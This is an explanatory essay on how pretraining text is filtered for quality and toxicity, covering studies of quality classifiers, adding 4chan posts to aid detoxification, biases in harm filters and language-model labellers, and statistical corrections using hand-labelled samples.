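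Models learn more from the pages the classifier selects than from random pages. In *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), models with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) averaged 31.2% on seven benchmarks after training on the classifier's selection, compared with 28.1% after training on random pages.

But the classifier had also learned to favour pages that look like questions and answers. "Why", "Answer:" and "ELI5", the forum's abbreviation, were among the words that raised a page's score most, while "Posted" and "Comments" lowered it. The largest sources of the pages it selected included Physics Forums, Stack Exchange and Reddit. None of the top fifteen was a newspaper or broadcaster, compared with five in a random selection. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) offers a similar explanation for some of the classifier's odd judgements: news articles are common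 on the web but largely absent from the classifier's high-quality examples.

Selecting for quality also doesn't necessarily remove harmful text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) trained a simple classifier to prefer pages like those in OpenWebText to random web pages, then applied it to sentences that mention a named person. It removed 45% of these sentences, but only about 31% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The flagged share of the remaining sentences was therefore about a quarter higher than before (0.693 / 0.55 = 1.26). Many of the flags were probably wrong, but the result doesn't support the idea that text resembling what Reddit users recommend is safer.

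### Adding 4chan on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether developers should exclude toxic text at all. They suspected that a model that has seen little toxic text has no clear internal representation of toxicity, so later attempts to suppress toxicity also damage something else.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space that these numbers describe. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measured a concept's *entanglement* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

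entanglement of concept i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

Here v_i and v_j are the concepts' directions, each with length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that changing the concept doesn't affect the others, and 1 means that another concept lies along the same line. In toy models with four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added examples.

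They then pretrained language models with about a billion parameters on mixtures of clean text from C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, and toxic text from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan posts in steps of 5%, up to 25% of the mixture. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers trained two models on each.

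To test whether adding 4chan text gave models a clearer representation of toxicity, the researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The models processed 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and the probes predicted how people had rated each one. Adding 25% of 4chan text raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the difference was statistically significant. Probes also reached high accuracy in more parts of the model, which helps a method that adjusts only the most informative parts.

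This method, called *steering*, shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Li and colleagues also tried a written instruction to be respectful, fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Other researchers built pairs of this form from Reddit votes. The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts. It also shows *loss*, the models' error in predicting ordinary web text, where lower is better.

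| Later treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, 4chan text made the models more toxic, as expected. After every treatment, the models trained on it were less toxic than those trained without it. The gain from fine-tuning was small, but the gains from DPO and steering were large, and the pattern was the same on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues chose the 10% mixture because it did best under steering on ToxiGen, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit. With more 4chan text, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed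 below that of the models trained without any.

Strong steering raised the loss more in the models whose training data included 4chan text, which is surprising if their representation of toxicity was less entangled. But weak steering was enough to make these models less toxic than the strongly steered clean models, and at a lower loss (2.65 compared with 2.88).

Adding 4chan text had little effect on general ability. Among models trained on equal amounts of text, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, was 31.2% without 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% 4chan text and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so all of these small models did only slightly better than chance. Their average on eight other benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%.

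Li and colleagues also used an automated attack to make the models produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both kinds of model. Strong steering reduced the success rate to 46% for the clean models and 38.5% for those trained with 10% 4chan text.

### Was it the toxicity or the forum?

Li and colleagues describe 4chan as "(almost) completely toxic" and label every post from the board as toxic. But readers found hate in only about a quarter of the same board's comments in 2019. Toxicity is broader than hate, so the toxic share is probably higher, but many of the posts added to the training data must have been harmless. If a quarter were hateful, the mixture with 10% 4chan text contained about 2.5% hateful text.

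The harmless posts could have contributed to the result. They are short, informal and argumentative, unlike most of C4, and many discuss race, religion and immigration, as the ToxiGen statements do. The study doesn't separate the effects of style and topic from the effect of the harmful posts. The researchers could have trained one set of models on the same amount of political argument from a less toxic forum, and another on 4chan posts that readers had judged harmless. If those models were as easy to detoxify as the study's 4chan models, the benefit would come from style or topic.

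There is some evidence that the models learned about toxicity itself. ToxiGen includes harmless statements about minority groups, so a probe can't do well just by detecting mentions of those groups. But a model might also get better at telling friendly statements from hostile ones by training on more discussion of these groups, hateful or not.

Another of the paper's tests suggests that topic played a part. Among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, the researchers counted about 6 toxic ones for the model trained without 4chan text and 11 for the model trained with it. The second list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", which are ordinary words for a group that the board often attacks. The first list similarly includes "Gay". Suppressing such a direction might make a model reluctant to mention these groups, and Perspective's scores wouldn't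 show this as a fault.

A developer deciding whether to add posts from this board can use the result without knowing why it works, but one deciding whether to keep hateful pages from elsewhere needs the missing comparison. The result may also not hold for larger models. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as many as these models, and a dataset that large may contain enough examples of even a rare kind of text.

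### Whose text do harm filters remove?

According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), most toxicity filters for pretraining text use lists of sites, lists of words or classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier found all three in their survey of 55 technical reports, but they tested only word lists and classifiers. A larger audit in 2026 also left out site lists. So there is little evidence about which groups lose text when a developer blocks whole sites, and the findings below can't fill that gap.

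C4's builders dropped every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports on a random sample of 100,000 dropped pages. A program sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "heterosexual", were the most likely to be on a dropped page. So the "clean" text in the 4chan experiment had also lost many pages that weren't toxic.

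Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often different filters removed mentions of named people. They used "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
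| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma dataset | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The harm filters removed more mentions of women than of men in each group, while the quality classifier removed more mentions of men. Subject matter explains part of the difference, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. Other removals were mistakes. The most frequent matches for the list of slurs included "married to" and "of white".

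Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, report larger differences. The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% for people who aren't transgender, and 61.4% of those that mentioned women, compared with 47.3% for men. But these are percentages of the sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so they show how often the list was responsible, not how much of each group's text the filters would remove from the web.

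Two linguistics students read 500 sentences for this audit and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so this result doesn't mean that the filters' precision on ordinary web text is 11.5%. Still, some of the flags were clearly mistakes. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it.

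The audit also included HateBERT, the detector given extra training on comments from banned Reddit forums. It flagged less than 1% of the sentences about any group. A filter that flags so little could hardly remove too much text about a minority, but it also wouldn't keep much hate out of a language model's training data. The researchers used its standard cut-off, which may be too high for web pages.

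The web page classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) is meant to distinguish pages that discuss a harmful subject from pages that are themselves toxic, but most of its false alarms were on pages that report harm. Such a classifier could remove a local newspaper report that quotes the people who attacked the Mill Street bakery.

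## How can these labels be checked and corrected, and are model-made labels better?

A researcher can read a few hundred posts to estimate how often provenance labels are wrong, then use that error rate to correct an estimate of how much harmful text a collection contains. Correcting the individual labels is harder, and methods for training on flawed labels have had mixed results. Language models are now the main cheap alternative. They can apply a written definition to each text for about a tenth of a cent, but their mistakes also follow patterns, so people still need to check a sample.

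### Reading 400 posts

Suppose a researcher has 20,000 posts from forum A, where people complain about immigrants, and 80,000 from forum B, the town noticeboard. Labelling by forum marks every post in A as harmful and every post in B as harmless, so 20% of the posts are labelled harmful.

To check this, the researcher draws 200 posts at random from each forum and asks people to judge them without knowing which forum they came from. Three readings of each post would cost about $100 at the price Hakimi and colleagues paid. The counts below are invented.

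| | Forum A, labelled harmful | Forum B, labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the collection | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Posts read | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful, according to the readers | 50 | 4 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 75% | 2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 69% to 81% | 0.8% to 5.2% |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for very small shares. With two harmful posts in 200, for example, it gives a lower limit below zero. The intervals in the table use log odds instead, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does. For forum B, the log odds of a harmful post are ln(4/196) = −3.89, with a standard error of √(1/4 + 1/196) = 0.505. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −2.90 and −4.88, which convert back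 to 5.2% and 0.8%.

The corrected total weights each forum by its size:

harmful posts = 20,000 × 0.25 + 80,000 × 0.02 = 6,600

The harmful share is therefore about 6.6%, a third of what the labels implied. Its standard error is:

√(0.2² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 200 + 0.8² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 200) = 0.010

This gives an interval from 4.6% to 8.6%. More than half of the uncertainty comes from forum B, because each harmful post that readers found there stands for 400 posts in the collection, compared with 100 in forum A.

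Recall needs the same weighting. Readers found 54 harmful posts, 50 of them in forum A, but the sample covers forum A four times as densely as forum B. Recall is therefore 5,000/6,600, or 76%, rather than 50/54, or 93%. Medical researchers call this Begg and Greenes' method, and *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains how to use it when only some patients have had a definitive test. The result depends heavily on the four harmful posts found in forum B. Across forum B's confidence interval, recall ranges from about 55% to 89%. Even if readers had found no harmful posts there, the forum's true share could still be 1.5%, or 1,200 posts.

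### Why the correction doesn't fix individual labels

The audit shows that about 15,000 of forum A's labels are wrong, but it identifies only 150 of them, so the researcher doesn't know which of the other 19,800 posts are harmless. A classifier trained on these posts would still learn that questions about visas are harmful.

The correction also applies only to the collection that people sampled. To reuse error rates on new data, researchers often turn to the Rogan–Gladen formula from epidemiology:

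true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a hand-checked sample to correct the results of a program that looks for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The program flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. In the sample of 200, it caught 52 of 63 flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 sound ones. The two kinds of error almost cancelled out, so the corrected share of flawed add-ons was 26.5%.

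The formula assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses it to count similar review comments, calls a version of this assumption plausible but untested. The assumption can fail badly for forum labels. Suppose forum A grows until it supplies 30% of the posts, while the mix of posts inside each forum stays the same. The true harmful share is then 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 8.9%. With the old recall of 76% and false alarm rate of 16%, the formula gives 23%, because it counts the forum's growth as growth in harm. Reusing each forum's harmful share is safer for forum labels, and reading a new sample is safest.

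For rare harms, a small audit may not be precise enough. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of content. If a labeller catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the measured share is 90% too high. An audit of 200 harmless posts is far too small to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

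### Keeping the labels that a trained model agrees with

One way to improve the training data is to discard suspicious labels. Ruan, Mac Namee and Dong (2021) tried this in *Pseudo-labelling Enhanced Media Bias Detection*, using the hyperpartisan news articles from the SemEval competition, whose winning team had found no use for the 754,000 publisher labels.

Ruan and colleagues trained the winning team's program on the hand-labelled articles, then ran it on the publisher-labelled ones. They kept only the articles where the program's prediction matched the publisher's label, and from these selected the ones with the most confident predictions. They then retrained the program on the hand-labelled and selected articles together.

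| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | 82.2% | 87.1% | 75.5% |
| Hand labels and selected publisher labels | 83.1% | 82.3% | 84.4% |

On the 628 test articles, the new program found about 28 more hyperpartisan articles but wrongly flagged about 22 more of the others. The net gain of six correct answers could easily be luck. Still, the publisher labels didn't make the program less accurate, whereas they did for most teams in 2019.

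The method filters out the calm report from a partisan site, because the program trained on hand labels classifies it as calm. But it also filters out any kind of partisanship the program can't recognise, so the selected articles mostly resemble what it has already learned. If both sources of labels make the same mistake, such as treating visa questions as hostile, it stays in the data.

### Penalising a model for recognising the publisher

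Another remedy is to keep the data but change the training. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) wanted to predict whether a news article leans left, centre or right. They used 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, and the website AllSides had rated each article individually. Only 3.11% of the articles were rated differently from their outlet, so publisher labels are much more accurate here than forum labels are for hate. That may be partly because AllSides picks articles to show each side's view of a political story, which would leave out much of an outlet's routine news.

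BERT labelled 79.83% of test articles correctly when it had trained on other articles from the same outlets, but only 36.75% when the test articles came from outlets it had not trained on. Always choosing the test set's most common class would have scored 41.67%. In a separate test, BERT correctly identified which of 73 outlets had published each article in 80.12% of cases.

Baly and colleagues tried two ways to stop it from relying on this. In *adversarial training*, a second classifier tries to identify the outlet from BERT's internal representation of the article, and BERT is penalised when the second classifier succeeds. BERT's training minimises this quantity:

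error in predicting the leaning − 0.7 × error in predicting the outlet

The other method trains on groups of three articles about the same topic. It makes the representations of two articles more similar if they share a leaning but come from different outlets, and less similar if they come from the same outlet but have different leanings.

| Method | Accuracy on unfamiliar outlets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.75% |
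| Adversarial training | 46.22% |
| Groups of three | 51.41% |
| Groups of three, plus profiles of the outlet's Twitter followers | 72.00% |

Both methods helped, though 51% is still a modest score with three classes, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. Using only the followers' profiles gave a score of 62.69%. When nearly all of an outlet's articles share its leaning, information about the outlet is more useful than the text, provided that information is also available for new outlets.

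Neither method transfers easily to labels based only on the publisher. If every article from an outlet has the same label, there are no differently labelled articles from that outlet to push apart. In adversarial training, a representation that contained no information about the outlet would also contain none about the label, because the outlet determines the label. The penalty can therefore remove only part of what identifies the outlet. This may be why a similar attempt on NELA-GT-2018, where all the labels came from publisher ratings, brought no significant improvement.

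### A few hand labels and many cheap ones

Researchers can also train a model on the posts that people labelled by hand for an audit. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examined sophisticated methods for training on noisy labels and found that they depended on a set of clean examples for tuning. Training directly on those clean examples often worked better, and even five per class were enough to remove most of the methods' advantage. Any new method for handling provenance labels should therefore have to outperform a model trained directly on the same hand labels.

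Model-made labels can still help when there are few hand labels. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, the researchers trained BERT on one hand-labelled hate speech dataset and adapted it to another, using all six ordered pairs of three datasets. LLaMA-3, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, labelled posts from the new dataset, and the researchers kept labels with at least 85% confidence. They then added hand labels in batches, replacing LLaMA's label when a post had both. The table shows the average AUC when they chose posts for hand-labelling at random.

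| Training labels from the new dataset | 200 hand labels | 1,000 hand labels | 2,000 hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.891 |
| LLaMA's labels and hand labels | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.899 |

Without any labels from the new dataset, BERT averaged 0.672. LLaMA's labels alone raised this to 0.861, so most of the gain required no hand labels. LLaMA itself scored 0.874. When the researchers obtained hand labels for the posts where LLaMA's labels were least certain, BERT needed between 200 and 800 of them to beat every method that used no hand labels.

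Judged against the existing hand labels, 7.3% of LLaMA's confident labels were wrong on one dataset, 24.2% on another and 35.2% on HateXplain. Nearly all the errors on HateXplain were false alarms. Some of these may not be real errors, because the researchers counted posts as "not hate" when HateXplain's annotators had reached no majority. A training set with equal numbers of posts from forums A and B would have 38.5% wrong labels. Forum labels might therefore help in the same way, but the study didn't test them.

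The combined method did worse than LLaMA on one dataset's official test set. LLaMA's AUC was 0.763, while the combined method reached 0.657 and 0.683 with 2,000 hand labels. Annotators had labelled tweets with certain hashtags or terms as hateful at different rates in that dataset's training and test data. A classifier trained on hand labels from one sample can therefore also learn patterns that don't hold in another.

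### People against models on TikTok

To compare human and model labels, Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on each kind to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They then tested the classifiers on comments that several crowdworkers had labelled. These are the results for one of the four classifiers.

| Who labelled the training comments | Number | Cost | Average F1 |
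|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3.5, an open model | 24,774 | Own hardware | 0.748 |

Three of the four classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2's labels scored higher than their counterparts trained on crowdworkers' labels. The fourth scored 0.718, compared with 0.740 for its counterpart. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowdworkers, because only one of them had read each training comment, while the test used a majority vote. GPT-5.2 therefore did better than single crowdworkers, but the study doesn't show that it would do better than a panel.

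The wording of the task affected GPT-5.2's labels, as it had the crowdworkers'. GPT-5.2 called 30.2% of the comments hostile when asked for a single verdict, but 21.8% when asked the crowdworkers' two questions, about topic and tone. The crowdworkers' share in the test data was 21.7%, but similar totals don't mean that they and GPT-5.2 labelled the same comments hostile. In the larger sample they read, crowdworkers confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had called hostile with the two questions. That is still about twice the precision of a forum label on 8chan, though the two figures rest on different definitions and samples.

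GPT-5.2 also made a version of the visa mistake. It flagged 49 percentage points more of the comments about border control than people did, and Qwen3.5 did slightly worse. Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. For classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels, 11% to 30% of errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. A moderator who reviews only the uncertain cases would therefore miss more of the mistakes.

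### Mistaking "you" for an insult

Many toxicity measurements, including several used to check provenance labels, come from Google's Perspective. Perspective stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and closes at the end of the year, so language models will probably replace it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open models on comments from news sites. They compared the models' judgments with a vote of crowdworkers, who had called 7.6% of 1.25 million comments toxic.

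Haiku flagged 22% of the comments, and its agreement with the crowd, measured by kappa, was about 0.25, compared with 0.43 for a single crowdworker. Its false alarms depended strongly on the word "you". Among comments the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowdworker flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". All seven models had this bias to some degree. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself increased the resulting distortion.

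This bias can create a false trend. Replies deep in a conversation contain "you" more often than opening comments do. In the crowd's labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, but in Haiku's labels it rises by 0.93. The standard correction for error rates makes this worse. Haiku catches about 65% of toxic comments and wrongly flags about 19% of the others, so the correction divides the trend by 0.65 − 0.19 = 0.46, which turns 0.93 into 2.02. The correction works when errors are equally common throughout the data, but when they are concentrated in one part, it enlarges the false trend they create.

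The problem doesn't show up in kappa either. When Yue and Vance had the models flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku's labels matched the crowd's better than those of the open model Gemma (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26), but only Gemma's labels showed toxicity falling with depth.

### Correcting conclusions with a random sample

A better correction measures the model's errors on randomly chosen texts and adds them back:

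corrected share = average model score on all texts + average of (hand label − model score) in a random sample

The audit of forums A and B is a simple case because every post from A scores 1 and every post from B scores 0. The labels give a total of 20,000 harmful posts. Correcting this total from the sample means subtracting 15,000 for harmless posts in A and adding 1,600 for harmful posts in B, which leaves 6,600. The same method works for trends and comparisons if the researcher knows each text's chance of being sampled and weights it accordingly. Yue and Vance used a version that samples more of the comments with the most influence on the trend. In simulations, a thousand hand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

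A language model can give a probability for each category, but researchers usually keep only the most likely category. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared the two approaches using three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B) on three datasets about opinion in news, hate speech and protests. Without hand labels, probabilities gave more accurate regression results in only five of nine comparisons. After correction with hand labels, they gave more accurate results in all nine, and reduced the error by 3% to 21% with the simple method above.

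Adding model labels to hand labels reduced the error only slightly for hate speech. Wang and Li used 300 hand-labelled comments to estimate how the share of hate speech differs between Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The typical error was 5.23 percentage points with hand labels alone and 4.66 with Sonnet's probabilities and a more elaborate correction. Qwen's uncorrected categories had a smaller error, 3.26 points, but a researcher without hand labels could not have known that.

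Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one hand labels supported. The best models gave wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of cases where hand labels showed none, missed 32% of the differences that hand labels showed and reversed another 4%. By choosing among models and prompt wordings, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where hand labels showed none.

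These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than today's, but better models may not solve the problem. Accuracy explained little of the variation in wrong conclusions, and Yue and Vance found a false trend with models from 2026. Baumann and colleagues found a false difference about 10% of the time when they used only 100 hand labels and no model labels. Corrections that combine hand and model labels also reduced false differences, but they missed more of the real ones, by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher has to decide which mistake matters more before choosing a method.

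### What a platform's record adds

A language model can label every text by the same written definition, which is impossible with provenance labels. For example, it can label a visa question posted in a hateful forum as harmless and a threat posted in a gardening forum as harmful. Researchers can also change the definition and relabel every text. Labelling 100,000 comments at GPT-5.2's price would cost about $108, so saving money is no longer a strong reason to prefer provenance labels.

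But a model that sees only the text lacks the earlier conversation, the author's history and the forum's unwritten rules, all of which the moderators had. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models separately for each of 15 Reddit forums, on that forum's comments. These models were 11.5% more accurate at moderation than much larger models without such training, and showing the larger models a few examples hardly helped. Adding a forum's name and rules isn't enough either, since the models that Alipour and colleagues tested did no better than chance on disputes between human moderators.

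The better source of labels therefore depends on what they are for. A developer needs a forum's past moderation decisions to predict what its moderators will remove. A model given a careful definition is probably a better start for finding comments that demean immigrants. Researchers can still use the forum's name to decide where to look and to help the model interpret a remark like "Give it a year".

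### What "free" labels cost

Researchers can collect provenance labels cheaply only while a platform gives them access to its data. In 2023 Twitter ended free access for most researchers. The same year, Reddit began charging heavy users and cut off Pushshift, an archive that had supplied data for many studies of the site. Such limits affect removal labels most, because collecting them requires repeated access to the same comments. This may be one reason a 2025 study still used comments that Reddit's moderators removed in 2016 and 2017, although rules and slang have changed since.

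Data collected through official access can also lack context. Hakimi and colleagues collected comments through TikTok's programme for researchers, which supplies the text of comments but not the videos. Neither the crowdworkers nor the models could see what a comment was replying to, and some comments can't be fully understood without the video.

Removal labels also raise a problem of consent that better access wouldn't solve, because they require a copy of text that somebody wanted gone. The largest Reddit collection left out comments that their authors had deleted, which respects their change of mind. But moderators also remove comments to protect other people, such as when someone posts a stranger's home address, and a dataset of removed comments can expose that address again. Removing usernames, as Hakimi and colleagues did, protects authors better than the people they write about. Sending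 the text to a company's language model for labelling shares it with another party.

Researchers can publish the comments' ID numbers and labels without the text. This protects people better, but then nobody else can look up the removed comments to repeat the audit.
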